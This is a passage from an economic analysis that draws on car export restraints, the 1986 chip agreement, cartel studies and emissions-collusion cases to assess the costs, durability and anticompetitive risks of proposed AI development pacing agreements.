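The researchers model the restraint as an implicit tax. A capped firm prices each car as if it cost more to make than it does, because selling that car uses up part of a limited allocation. The researchers estimated this tax for every year, then set it to zero to calculate what all the firms would have charged, and what people would have bought, without the restraint.

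The comparison showed that the restraint raised Japanese prices substantially and American prices only slightly. Up to 1990, American consumers lost about $13 billion and American car makers gained about $10 billion in profit, leaving the country about $3 billion worse off. A tariff would have left the country about $8.3 billion better off than the restraint did, because the US government would have collected the revenue.

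All of these totals are very uncertain. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate could be off by chance, was about $7 billion on the $10 billion profit gain and $7.5 billion on the $3 billion net loss. The study provides fairly good evidence that money moved from car buyers to car makers, but it doesn't establish whether the United States as a whole lost or gained. An estimate of the cost of a few months' delay in AI would probably be no more precise, because there is a much shorter history to work from.

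### Which years the limit was binding

The table gives two measures from Berry and colleagues' study. The first compares Japanese imports with the limit, including utility vehicles and exports to Puerto Rico, which had their own allowances. The second is the implicit tax, with its standard error in brackets. Import years run from April to March.

| Year | Imports above or below the limit | Implicit tax per Japanese car |
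|---|---|---|
| 1981 | +813 | −$85 (187) |
| 1982 | −1,302 | −$22 (228) |
| 1983 | +19,194 | $1 (248) |
| 1984 | +15,250 | $403 (245) |
| 1985 | +99,407 | $361 (303) |
| 1986 | +12,707 | $675 (307) |
| 1987 | −128,617 | $1,558 (353) |
| 1988 | −390,696 | $1,490 (379) |
| 1989 | −490,080 | $1,277 (458) |
| 1990 | −594,172 | $1,063 (469) |

The two columns conflict, because the estimated tax is about zero in the early years, when imports were close to the limit, and highest after 1986, when Japan was shipping far fewer cars than the limit allowed.

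The restraint's effect in its first three years depends on what Japanese firms would have sold without it. Feenstra noted that imports had been growing by 14% a year and then fell by 9%, and inferred that the restraint had kept out at least 180,000 cars in its first year. But banks' prime lending rate was almost 19% in 1981, and few people were buying cars. Berry and colleagues thought that Japanese firms might not have sold more even without the restraint. The firms might even have shipped cars they couldn't sell yet, since MITI based future allocations on market share and dealers could store the cars until demand recovered. Imports could then have matched the limit even if it wasn't holding them back. However, many journalists at the time reported that basic Japanese models were hard to find, which fits Feenstra's account better.

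Nelson agrees with Berry and colleagues about the first two years, but dates the sharp increase in prices and US profits to 1983 and 1984. Crandall also finds a large effect in 1983, about $1,700 a car, where Berry and colleagues find none. Their estimates again differ mainly because of how they treat the exchange rate. Crandall assumes that a strong dollar would have made Japanese cars much cheaper, while Berry and colleagues found that exchange rates had almost no effect on Japanese firms' costs in dollars.

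The exchange rate may also explain the odd results after 1986. Aizcorbe (2007), in *Japanese exchange rates, export restraints, and auto prices in the 1980s*, used the exchange rate to test whether the export limit was binding. If it was, a stronger yen should not affect the price of American cars, because Japanese firms would still ship as many cars as they were allowed and sell them for whatever buyers would pay. If the limit was not binding, a stronger yen would make Japanese cars more expensive, and some buyers would switch to American cars and push up the price of those too.

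Aizcorbe used quarterly transaction prices for 61 American-built models. After 1986, the prices of 27 of them rose significantly when the yen strengthened, and only four fell significantly. A 10% rise in the yen increased the average price of American cars by about 1.2%. This is good evidence that the export limit was no longer binding, and Crandall, writing at the time, also thought it was largely irrelevant by 1987. The results for earlier years were inconclusive. The exchange rate significantly affected the prices of only eight models, which could be because the limit was binding or because American cars were poor substitutes for Japanese ones.

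The dollar lost about half its value against the yen between 1985 and 1988, which raised Japanese prices. Exchange rates hardly affect costs in Berry and colleagues' model, so their estimate of the implicit tax may have absorbed some or all of that increase. Their result could still be partly right, because MITI assigned shares to individual firms. One maker may have used up its allocation while others had plenty left, and the totals wouldn't show it.

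The export restraints were therefore most likely to have been binding from 1984 to 1986, and almost as likely in 1983. Estimates that put most of the damage in the late 1980s deserve less weight.

### Car makers outside the limit

Dinopoulos and Kreinin (1988), in *Effects on the U.S.-Japan Auto VER on European Prices*, found that European car makers, whose sales in the United States were not restricted, raised their prices by nearly a third. The paper's three estimation methods included a hedonic regression like Feenstra's. By 1984, the United States was losing more to European car makers ($3.4 billion) than to the Japanese firms that had accepted the restraint ($2.4 billion). In 1982, the arrangement cost about $180,000 for each American job it saved.

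European firms mostly responded by charging more rather than by taking over the market. In Crandall's figures, imports from countries other than Japan made up 5.5% of US car sales in 1981 and 5.2% in 1984. European firms still sold more cars because the total market grew, and Atsumi cites work by Pinelopi Goldberg showing that German brands gained sales. The share of imports from outside Japan jumped only in 1986, to 7.6%, as Hyundai of South Korea arrived with a cheap small car.

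Steel turned out differently because dozens of countries made it and buyers cared less about where it came from. The United States negotiated limits with many exporting countries, but when some cut back, others expanded. Crandall estimates that the first steel restraints raised US prices by only 1.2 to 3.5% in 1971 and 1972. The later agreement aimed to hold imports of finished steel to 18.5% of the market, but total steel imports still had a 23% share in 1986.

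Several European countries also limited imports of Japanese cars. De Melo and Messerlin (1988), in *Effects of European VERs*, report that French buyers switched to Italian and German cars. This reduced the damage, but the restraint still raised French car prices by about 9% in 1984 and 1985. *Counting the Cost of Voluntary Export Restrictions in the European Car Market* estimates that restraints cost the United Kingdom £95 million to £130 million a year, more than twice as much as a tariff with the same effect on British production.

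### Building factories inside the limit

The restraint applied only to imported cars, so cars that Japanese firms built in the United States were exempt. Honda began building cars there in 1982, Toyota in 1984 through a joint venture with General Motors, and Nissan, which already made light trucks there, in 1985. In *Carwars*, Levinsohn (1997) treats this investment as a result of the restraint. Japanese firms built about 254,000 cars in the United States in 1985 and 1.3 million in 1990. By 1993 they were building more cars there than they shipped there from Japan.

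The restraint was probably not the only reason Japanese firms built factories in America. Honda had set up its American manufacturing company in 1978 and Nissan in 1980, before the restraint began. Congress was considering a law that would have required foreign firms to use American parts and labour, and after 1985 the strong yen made it expensive to build cars in Japan. Still, the new factories let Japanese firms expand despite the limit. De Melo and Tarr, in *Vers under Imperfect Competition and Foreign Direct Investment*, put the cost of the restraint at about $10 billion in a simple simulation, and about 10% less in their preferred version, which allowed new firms to enter. The modest difference suggests that entry, at least as they modelled it, did little to protect buyers.

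American Compass' *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit* describes the factories as a success. According to the paper, the limit led to eight new assembly plants and more than 100,000 jobs within a decade, and gave American car makers time to catch up. American car makers needed 25% less labour to build a car in 1989 than in 1979.

US carmakers did not immediately use the time the restraint gave them. According to Crandall's figures, real investment in the US motor industry fell by about a third from 1981 to 1983, rose above its old level in 1984 and climbed sharply in 1985, with some of the new money coming from Japanese firms. Executives' large bonuses in 1984 caused considerable public anger. The restraint gave the firms time and money but did not require them to spend either on better cars.

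### Memory chips, 1986

The US-Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986 is a closer match for AI in one respect, because chip customers were used to steep price falls. It covered DRAM, the main memory chip in computers, and EPROM, a chip that keeps its contents without power. Japanese firms had expanded so fast in DRAM that most American producers, including Intel, had stopped making it. The remaining American firms accused the Japanese firms of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home.

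The agreement set minimum prices instead of limiting the number of chips. The US Commerce Department calculated a price floor for each Japanese company from that company's costs, and MITI agreed to monitor export prices in other countries too. In early 1987 MITI pressed Japanese firms to cut production, and in April the United States imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods because, in its view, Japan had not kept its promises.

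DRAM prices stopped falling and then rose, and by 1988 computer makers were struggling to get enough chips. The agreement explains only part of this, since computer sales were booming and some firms had trouble producing the next generation of chips. But the price floors and production cuts kept Japanese firms from responding to the boom as quickly as they might have.

Japanese producers made large profits from the shortage. Texas Instruments and Micron, the main American firms still selling DRAM to other companies, also did well, and American EPROM makers benefited because they had not yet left their market. Computer makers and their customers paid the higher prices. American firms that had abandoned DRAM mostly stayed out, and a plan by several of them to build a joint factory collapsed in early 1990, after prices had fallen again.

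The lasting change was the rise of South Korean producers. Samsung had entered the DRAM business in 1983 and lost money for several years. The high prices of 1987 and 1988 made it profitable just as it was adding capacity, and by the early 1990s it was the world's largest DRAM producer. Korean firms also had strong parent companies and invested heavily through downturns, so they might have caught up eventually without the agreement, but it gave them a few profitable years when they most needed them. In 1992 Micron filed a dumping complaint against the Korean producers.

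### How well the comparison fits AI

Japan restrained the firms that were winning, after their established American rivals had asked for protection. A voluntary pacing agreement would restrain the leading AI developers and leave outside rivals free. Like General Motors or the European car makers, those rivals could charge more or try to catch up while the best products stood still. The car case therefore offers little evidence about whether a voluntary agreement would shut out challengers. It is more relevant to Amodei's November proposal for compulsory rules, which would also bind challengers once they got close enough to the frontier.

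The two cases are more alike in how companies and governments deal with each other. Japanese firms were willing to limit exports and wanted a government to take responsibility, partly for legal protection. Their government then kept the limit for nine years after Washington stopped asking for it. A profitable AI agreement could also outlast the danger that justified it. Unless the agreement required safety work, there would be no guarantee that developers would use the time for it, just as there was none that US carmakers would use their time to build better cars.

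Japan limited the number of cars it exported but not their quality, and in the first year better quality made up for about two thirds of the price rise. A cap on AI capability differs most in that it would hold back quality while letting developers serve as many customers as they liked. The car studies are therefore a poor guide to how large an AI overcharge would be.

Voluntary export restraints are a better guide to a cap on computing power. Developers with a limited amount of computing power for training would have a strong reason to get more out of it, just as car makers earned more from each car they were allowed to ship by adding features such as air-conditioning. Those features didn't undermine the purpose of the car restraint, but getting more capability out of each chip could defeat the purpose of a safety limit, because a model can be dangerous even if it was trained with little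 computing power.

None of the pacing proposals gives each developer a share of the market, the way MITI did for carmakers. Under a common ceiling on capability, a smaller developer could keep improving until it caught up with the leaders, and developers could still take customers from one another. The Isuzu problem would appear only if an agreement divided a scarce resource, such as computing power, according to past use. Developers might then also run training they didn't need to protect their allocations.

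How quickly outsiders could expand depends on the type of work. A cloud company can add capacity to run open-weight models much faster than Toyota could build a factory, so for routine tasks the AI market could behave like steel, where other suppliers made up most of the shortfall. The market for work that only the newest models can do is more like the car market of 1984, and the European car makers' example suggests that outsiders with models nearly as good might raise their prices before trying to win more customers.

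## What cartels have done to prices and to technical progress

Governments backed the restraints on cars and chips, but most cartels are private agreements, usually secret. Economists have studied hundreds of them. The typical cartel raises prices by roughly 15 to 25% and lasts about five years. There is much less evidence on agreements to hold back technology, which are closer to what AI developers have in mind. The three best-documented cases all concern engine exhaust.

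### How much cartels raise prices

*Cartel overcharges* (Connor, 2014) collects 2,041 estimates from more than 700 studies and court decisions. The median overcharge was 23% and the mean was at least 49%. A small number of very large overcharges pulled up the mean, so the median is a better guide to an ordinary case. About 6% of the cartel episodes had no effect on prices. International cartels had a median overcharge 38% higher than domestic ones, and overcharges have trended downward since 1945.

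Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, argue that many of the estimates in Connor's collection are unreliable. Some researchers wrongly assume that without the cartel, the price would have equalled the cost of production. If a product costs 100 to make and sells for 120 under ordinary competition and 132 under a cartel, the overcharge is 10%, but these researchers would report 32%. Others compare prices before and during the cartel and attribute the whole difference to the cartel, even if raw materials became more expensive in the meantime.

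To correct for such errors, Boyer and Kotchoni used 1,119 cartel episodes from an earlier version of the collection, with overcharge estimates ranging from zero to 1,800%. The true overcharge could depend on factors such as how long the cartel lasted, where and when it operated, and whether its members were found guilty or pleaded guilty. The estimation method and the type of publication the estimate appeared in could affect only the estimate. They then made the correction in three steps.

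1. They estimated how all these facts relate to the reported overcharge, using only the episodes with overcharges above zero and up to 49%, where they judged the data most reliable.
2. Leaving out the highest estimates could distort the results, so they added a term that adjusts for how likely each episode was to fall within that range.
3. They predicted every cartel's overcharge from the facts about the cartel alone, dropping the effect of the method and the publication.

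The correction lowers the median from 23% to 16.0% and the mean from 45.5% to 15.5%. The change in the median is fairly modest and easy to believe. The much larger drop in the mean is harder to trust, because predictions based on a few broad characteristics tend to cluster near the middle. The method could therefore easily classify a cartel's real doubling of prices as a measurement error.

Small overcharges are common too. Padilla, Andreu and colleagues report in *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges* that more than one in five cartels in a cleaned version of Connor's data overcharged by less than 10%. They work for a consultancy and appear as expert witnesses in cartel cases, where defendants often argue that the overcharge was small, but the figure comes from a study for the European Commission. They also cite a newer edition of Connor's survey, in which the median overcharge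 for 2000 to 2019 is 21%.

A joint delay of about six weeks by AI developers could cost customers as much per month as a typical cartel does, although a cartel goes on overcharging for years. If the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5.3 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for science questions, a delay of 32 days leaves customers paying 16% above the trend, and a delay of 45 days leaves them paying 23% above it. This assumes, as before, that nothing else lowers prices in the meantime. The developers would gain less than a cartel's members, because the delay would also postpone the fall in their own costs.

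### How long cartels last and what ends them

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed dozens of studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. Average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across samples. The 10-year average comes from legal Japanese export cartels, which had state support. Among 42 international cartels that US and European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, the average was about five years, but many lasted only one year and a few lasted more than fifteen. A cartel in aluminium phosphide collapsed within a year because one of the main producers refused to cooperate. All these samples leave out undiscovered cartels, which may have lasted longer or shorter.

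Economists have traditionally expected cheating to destroy cartels. Suppose n equal firms share a monopoly profit of M in each period. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns M/n every period. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes nearly all of M once, and then earns nothing because they retaliate. If the firm values a dollar in the next period at d dollars today, it does better by keeping to the agreement when

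M/n × 1/(1 − d) ≥ M, or d ≥ 1 − 1/n

A cartel of two firms can last only if each values a dollar next period at 50 cents or more today. The threshold rises to 75 cents with four firms and 90 cents with ten. A period is the time rivals take to notice cheating and respond, so slow detection makes a cartel harder to sustain.

In practice, cartels end more often because of problems other than cheating. In Levenstein and Suslow's close study of 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries, new competitors were the main cause of disruption in just over a third. Failed bargaining, for example over how to divide sales when conditions changed, ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. In broader samples of international cartels, cheating or internal conflict accounted for 24% to 59% of breakdowns, but those studies don't separate secret cheating from open disagreement.

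Cheating is less of a problem partly because successful cartels work hard to prevent it. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, members reported their sales to one another every month. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less than its quota. European cardboard makers sent their figures to a Swiss company, which returned only the totals.

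### Whether a pacing agreement would hold

Secret training runs would be harder to detect than secret discounts. A firm that undercuts a price cartel has to tell its customers about the lower price, and they may tell its rivals. An AI developer could train a forbidden model and use it only inside the company, where rivals might not learn of it for many months. The reward for cheating could also be larger. Rivals can match a price cut, but a developer that gets ahead might use its better model to build the next one and stay ahead. The formula above assumes that retaliation eliminates the cheater's advantage, so it probably understates the incentive to cheat. A pacing agreement would therefore be weaker than most cartels unless it placed evaluators inside the companies, in which case it might be stronger.

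Cartels are also harder to sustain when firms are impatient. Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, presumably because firms then cared less about future profits. A developer that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry would also be impatient, and so more likely to break an agreement. Padilla and colleagues add that impatient firms can still sustain a cartel if they keep the overcharge low, because a small overcharge leaves less to gain from cheating. By the same logic, developers would find it easier to keep to a slight slowdown than to a severe one.

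The longer an agreement lasts, the more new competitors threaten it. American salt producers formed one cartel after another in the nineteenth century, and each collapsed within a year or two because others could start making salt too easily. Training a frontier model is much harder, but Chinese developers could still catch up during a slowdown of a year or two. The members would then have to loosen the limit or let outsiders pass them.

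The small number of frontier developers should make it easier for them to agree, though the evidence for this is less clear than the formula implies. Levenstein and Suslow describe a study by George Symeonidis of legal British cartels, which found that collusion became more common as industries became more concentrated, up to a point, but was less common in the most concentrated industries. This may be because the largest firms were too unequal to agree, or because they could avoid competing without a formal agreement. Larger groups have usually relied on a trade association to organise them. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could organise a pacing agreement in the same way.

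Unequal positions among the companies may be the hardest problem. A common ceiling on capability lets rivals catch up with the leader, while a limit on how fast each company may improve preserves the leader's advantage. The leader and its rivals therefore have reason to argue for different kinds of limit, even if all of them sincerely want to slow down. American pasta makers failed to keep prices up in the 1930s, when the law allowed them to cooperate, because the large, efficient firms wanted a much lower price than the small ones.

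The developers would also have to keep renegotiating, because a threshold that seems cautious in January could be out of date by June. Cartels cope fairly well with foreseeable changes, such as the ordinary business cycle, but sudden shocks and very rapid growth tend to break them up. A quarrel over the next threshold therefore seems at least as likely as a secret training run to end a pacing agreement.

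### The smog case

The cartels in Connor's collection mostly fixed prices or divided up customers. In the 1960s, the US government accused American car makers of jointly holding back a technology.

By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. In July 1955 the car makers agreed to license their patents on pollution-control equipment to one another. The federal government encouraged them to work together on the problem, according to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*. But in January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of "hindering and delaying" the development of such equipment as far back as 1953. The suit named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators.

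Sharing patents can speed up progress because every company can use the best design, but it can also remove the incentive to look for a better one. The government alleged that car makers had agreed to share their patents, to install pollution-control equipment on the same date, and to value outside inventors' patents jointly so that they would not bid against one another. A car maker that had to share its invention with its rivals could not use it to sell cleaner cars than theirs, and if all of them installed the equipment on the same date, none would look bad for being late.

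California law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved at least two devices. In early 1964 the car makers told the state that they could not have their own systems ready before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory for the 1966 models, and the car makers met that deadline. The delay ended because companies outside the agreement had a working product and the law gave them a way to sell it.

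No court ever decided whether the accusation was true. A grand jury spent eighteen months on the case and returned no indictment, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). The government and the companies then negotiated a settlement in which the companies admitted nothing, and the judge approved it in October 1969. New York State, Los Angeles County and others had tried to block the settlement because a judgment against the companies would have helped them claim triple damages. In later private litigation, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. The case is therefore good evidence of how competitors might slow a technology down, but not of how much time the public lost.

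The 1969 settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to relax these terms, but the judge set the change aside because the department had not explained it or asked for public comment. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then allowed lawful joint research but still prohibited any agreement to delay equipment or "otherwise restrain individual decisions as to installation dates". The car makers also had to license the old shared patents royalty-free to anyone who asked.

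By 1982, the court was treating joint research and an agreed delay as separate matters. A column in El Financiero (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI between sharing safety research and agreeing to cap computing power or delay models.

### Exhaust-cleaning tanks and truck engines

In July 2021 the European Commission fined two German car groups over a similar agreement, and this time the companies admitted it. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Car makers can remove most of them by spraying a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires either more frequent refills or a bigger tank, which takes up space that buyers would rather use for luggage.

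Engineers from BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss the technology. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and how far cars should be able to travel between refills. They also told each other how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each company then knew that the others would not try to win customers with a cleaner car. The Commission found that the companies had illegally avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It did not find that they had agreed to break emissions law.

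The fines came to €875 million, of which Volkswagen owed about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation had been acceptable, including work on AdBlue quality standards and a standard filler neck for the tanks.

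*Colluding Against Environmental Regulation*, by Alé-Chilet, Chen, Li and Reynaert, models the European car market from 2007 to 2018, including what buyers would pay for luggage space and convenience. It compares the cars that the companies sold with the cars they would have sold with larger tanks. The car makers gained by saving money, and their customers gained roomier cars that needed fewer refills. But the harm to everyone who breathed the exhaust was greater than these gains, and the paper estimates the net loss to society at roughly €1.6 billion to €5.6 billion.

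They also explain why the companies needed one another. In their account, the tanks were too small for the cars to meet the emission limits on the road. A company that used small tanks alone would have stood out and risked a large penalty. If all three used them, regulators had less reason to suspect any one company, and each could expect a smaller penalty. This goes further than the Commission's decision, which did not depend on the cars having broken the limits.

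From 1997 to 2011, a cartel of European truck makers that included MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF coordinated list prices. They also agreed on when to introduce engines that met each new European emission standard and on how to pass the cost on to customers. Under this agreement, no company would offer cleaner engines before the law required them. MAN avoided a fine by reporting the cartel, but the European Commission fined the other four €2.9 billion in 2016 and fined Scania €880 million in 2017 for taking part. When Royal Mail and BT sued DAF in Britain, the tribunal put the overcharge at 5%. Because the cartel did several things at once, we can't tell from that figure how much the agreed timing contributed.

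### Holding back protection and holding back capability

The AdBlue agreement helped customers but harmed bystanders, because it held back a technology that protects the public. AI developers propose to hold back capability that could endanger the public, so a pacing agreement that worked as intended would reduce public risk but make customers wait longer for better models. The €1.6 billion to €5.6 billion loss in the AdBlue case came from additional pollution. The equivalent for AI would be additional danger, which a pacing agreement is meant to reduce, so the figure can't be used to estimate the losses from such an agreement.

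The difference also affects how strong an agreement companies need. Most people won't pay much extra for a car that is cleaner than the law requires, because the benefit goes mainly to others. Competition to reduce exhaust was probably already weak, so the companies needed little more than an understanding among engineers to suppress it. Customers pay a great deal for more capable AI, so an agreement to hold back capabilities would have to overcome much stronger competitive pressure and would harm customers more if it succeeded.

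The exhaust cases do apply directly to one kind of AI agreement, a common safety standard that becomes a ceiling. Suppose several developers agree on which tests a model must pass before release. If each remains free to test more thoroughly and to advertise it, the standard is only a minimum. If they also come to understand that nobody will do more, they are in much the same position as the German car makers with their tanks. Developers would be tempted to reach such an understanding because extra testing costs money and a company that does more makes the others look careless.

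One possible form of cooperation Felstead lists is an agreement to pause development if a model crosses certain safety thresholds. Such a pause would depend on a specific danger, unlike the dates agreed in the truck case. The truck makers waited because the law did not yet require anything better. AI developers who stopped only after a dangerous test result, and who had to show what they were doing about it, would have a much better answer to the charge that safety was a pretext.

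### When price-fixers innovate more

A cartel that fixes prices does not necessarily slow technical progress, and might even speed it up by giving firms more money for research and a better return on their inventions.

In *How Does Price Competition Affect Innovation?*, Hyo Kang studied 461 US collusion cases from 1975 to 2016. Kang compared the patents of colluding firms with those of similar firms outside the cartels, before, during and after the collusion. While colluding, the firms filed more patents and worked in a wider range of technical fields. Their patenting fell back when the cartels broke up, which makes it less likely that they were becoming more inventive anyway.

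The British evidence is less favourable to cartels. Symeonidis found that the number of innovations from research-intensive industries did not change after a 1956 law led to the end of most price-fixing agreements in Britain. Kang's results would suggest a fall. However, Symeonidis counted innovations while Kang measured patenting, and a firm can file many patents without producing much that is new. Levenstein and Suslow also cite Jonathan Baker's argument that established firms in a cartel are slower than newcomers to adopt innovations. New technology ended four of the 54 cartels in one of the samples they reviewed.

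Neither study supports the claim that a pacing agreement would leave innovation unharmed. The firms in both had agreed on prices but could still compete in research, whereas a pacing agreement restricts research and not prices. Kang's results would be more relevant if AI developers fixed their prices and spent the proceeds on research, and that would probably speed up the race.

Studies of joint decisions about research fit pacing better. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin modelled two firms that choose their research spending together and then compete for customers. A firm's research takes customers away from its rival, but it also helps the rival if some of the knowledge leaks out. The firms take these effects into account only when they decide together. In the model, deciding together raises research spending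 if more than half of the benefit leaks to the rival and lowers it if less than half does.

By this reasoning, AI developers acting together would do more safety research, because a method that prevents a disaster at one company can usually prevent it at another, and all of them would suffer from the public reaction to a disaster. They would do less capability research, because much of its reward comes from taking customers from rivals. That is roughly what supporters of pacing want. But the firms in the model ignore their customers' losses, and real developers may too. They could cut capability research further than safety requires because doing so is profitable.

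### Where the competition goes instead

Firms that stop competing in one way often compete harder in another. Economists call this semicollusion. Chaim Fershtman and Neil Gandal (1994) showed in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion* that it can leave the firms worse off than if they had never colluded.

An invented example shows how fixing prices can lead firms to spend more on research and end up with less profit. Two firms compete on price and earn 40 each. Either could spend 30 on extra research, but that would bring in only 20 more in sales, so neither does. Then they fix a high price, which raises their total earnings to 120, or 60 each. Each customer is now worth more, so a better product brings in more money. If only one firm does the extra research, it earns 95 and the other earns 25. The first firm keeps 65 after paying for the research, more than the 60 it would earn otherwise, so it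 goes ahead. The other firm then does better by matching it, because each firm would again earn 60 and keep 30 after paying for research. Both end up with less than the 40 they earned before they fixed the price.

Norwegian cement makers sold through a joint agency that divided the home market according to how much each company could produce. This gave each company a reason to build more capacity than the country needed, and the agency exported the surplus cement. In Britain, companies in some industries apparently competed through advertising instead of price while they had price-fixing agreements. Their advertising fell slightly after the agreements ended.

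A pacing agreement would shift competition away from capability, and some of this shift could benefit customers. If several developers reach the same ceiling, their models will become more alike, and customers will have less reason to pay extra for one of them. Price competition could then become fiercer. Developers could also put more effort into speed, reliability and products for particular professions. Felstead expects companies to keep competing on their own strengths even if they cooperate closely on safety.

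If the agreement restricted only training runs, developers could use the waiting time to build data centres, collect data and test new methods on small models. They would then all be ready to advance quickly when the limit expired. The agreement would have postponed progress without making it more gradual, and customers would have waited longer for little gain in safety.

The developers could try to prevent this by restricting more. American sugar refiners did so in the late 1920s and 1930s. They met every week to run their agreement, and when members found new ways to win customers, the group wrote rules against those methods. A pacing agreement might begin by limiting the size of training runs, then limit improvements made after training, and later the computing power a model may use to answer a question. Each new limit could have a sound safety reason, unlike a rule against discounts,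 but it would also take away another way for developers to compete.

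## Whether joint safety limits protect leading firms from rivals

New competitors have broken up more cartels than cheating has, because a secret agreement on prices doesn't bind a company that never joined. A safety agreement can come to bind outsiders if governments write its terms into law or large customers refuse to buy from developers that don't meet them. Small firms may then be unable to afford compliance, or the standard may match what the leaders already do. A limit may also preserve the leaders' advantage by keeping every firm in its current position.

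### The cost of complying

A large firm that sells at a loss to drive out a small rival loses more money than the rival does, because it sells more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that the large firm may do better by raising the rival's costs. It benefits at once, even if the rival stays in the market, because a firm with higher costs sells less or charges more. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

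Suppose a safety audit costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, and 20% for one with revenue of $100 million. If the smaller developer was making a profit of $15 million a year, it now loses $5 million a year and will probably close. The larger one can recover the cost by raising prices 0.2%, or by picking up $40 million of the smaller one's sales if half of that is profit.

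The real sums may be larger. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year at its August rate, so the contract's $200 million a year is about 0.3% of revenue. A smaller developer has fewer models to examine and would need a smaller contract, but it would probably spend a larger share of its revenue on it.

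Salop and Scheffman also worked out when a rule that raises everyone's costs still pays the leader. Suppose a dominant firm has a share m of the market, and many small rivals sell at whatever price it sets. A rule adds R to what it costs the rivals to supply one more unit. If the leader keeps its own output the same, the price rises by

R × 1 / (1 + e / ((1 − m) × s))

Here, when the price rises 1%, customers cut their purchases by e percent and the small rivals expand by s percent. The leader gains if its own average cost rises by less than the price does. With m at 60%, e at 1 and s at 2.5, the price rises by half of R. A rule that adds $10 to the rivals' cost per unit therefore raises the price by $5, and the leader benefits if the rule adds less than $5 to its own cost per unit.

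An audit fee stays the same however many customers a developer serves, so a small rival that pays it and stays in business has no reason to raise its price. The fee weakens competition only if it makes the rival close or keeps a new one from starting. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that earlier theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. A duty to monitor every conversation for misuse would impose such a cost, since monitoring grows with use.

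### Fewer new cement makers

Some of the most detailed evidence on compliance costs and entry comes from the cement industry. Cement is so heavy and cheap that most of it travels less than 200 miles, so the typical American market has only about four producers. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, existing plants needed new operating permits, and anyone building a new plant also had to pay for environmental certification, which industry sources put at $5 million to $10 million. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012), which uses data from 1980 to 1999, reports 15 entries before the change and four after it.

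Ryan modeled how cement makers decide whether to enter, expand or close, and inferred the cost of each step from their actual decisions. Ryan then simulated the same market with the entry costs from before and after 1990. In a market that began with two established firms and two possible entrants, the higher post-1990 costs reduced the time the market had four sellers by 40%. The price rose from about $67 to $68 a ton, and the largest firm's profit rose by 6%. In a market that began with no firms, producers earned less than they did with the earlier costs, because they all had to pay the higher entry cost.

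The size of the effect is uncertain. Ryan estimates that the average cost of entry rose by about $40 million, several times the cost of certification. Delay and legal risk might account for the difference, or something else may have discouraged new plants in the 1990s. Exits also fell, from 51 to six, so the 1980s may have been a more turbulent decade. Given the wide margin of error, entry costs could have risen by as little as the cost of certification. Ryan also leaves out the benefits of cleaner air, which were the reason for the law.

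The cement rules put an extra burden on new plants. An AI rule that required tests of every new frontier model would apply to the leaders at least as often as to newcomers, so it should protect the leaders less. It would resemble the cement case more if it exempted models already on sale.

### Customers who drop the small supplier

Even a firm that can afford to comply may lose customers who doubt that it does. Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Websites use outside suppliers to sell advertising, host videos and count visitors, and many of these suppliers handle personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used in 2018.

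A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. The websites may have thought large suppliers were better at their work or less likely to get them into legal trouble. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* also finds that Google lost less than other suppliers, and that websites changed their behaviour even where the law did not apply.

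By the end of 2018 the overall rise in concentration had disappeared, though advertising suppliers were still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Websites may have panicked at first and then calmed down, or they may have learned that they could ignore the law, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The use of suppliers had also been growing for years, which would have hidden part of any lasting drop in their use.

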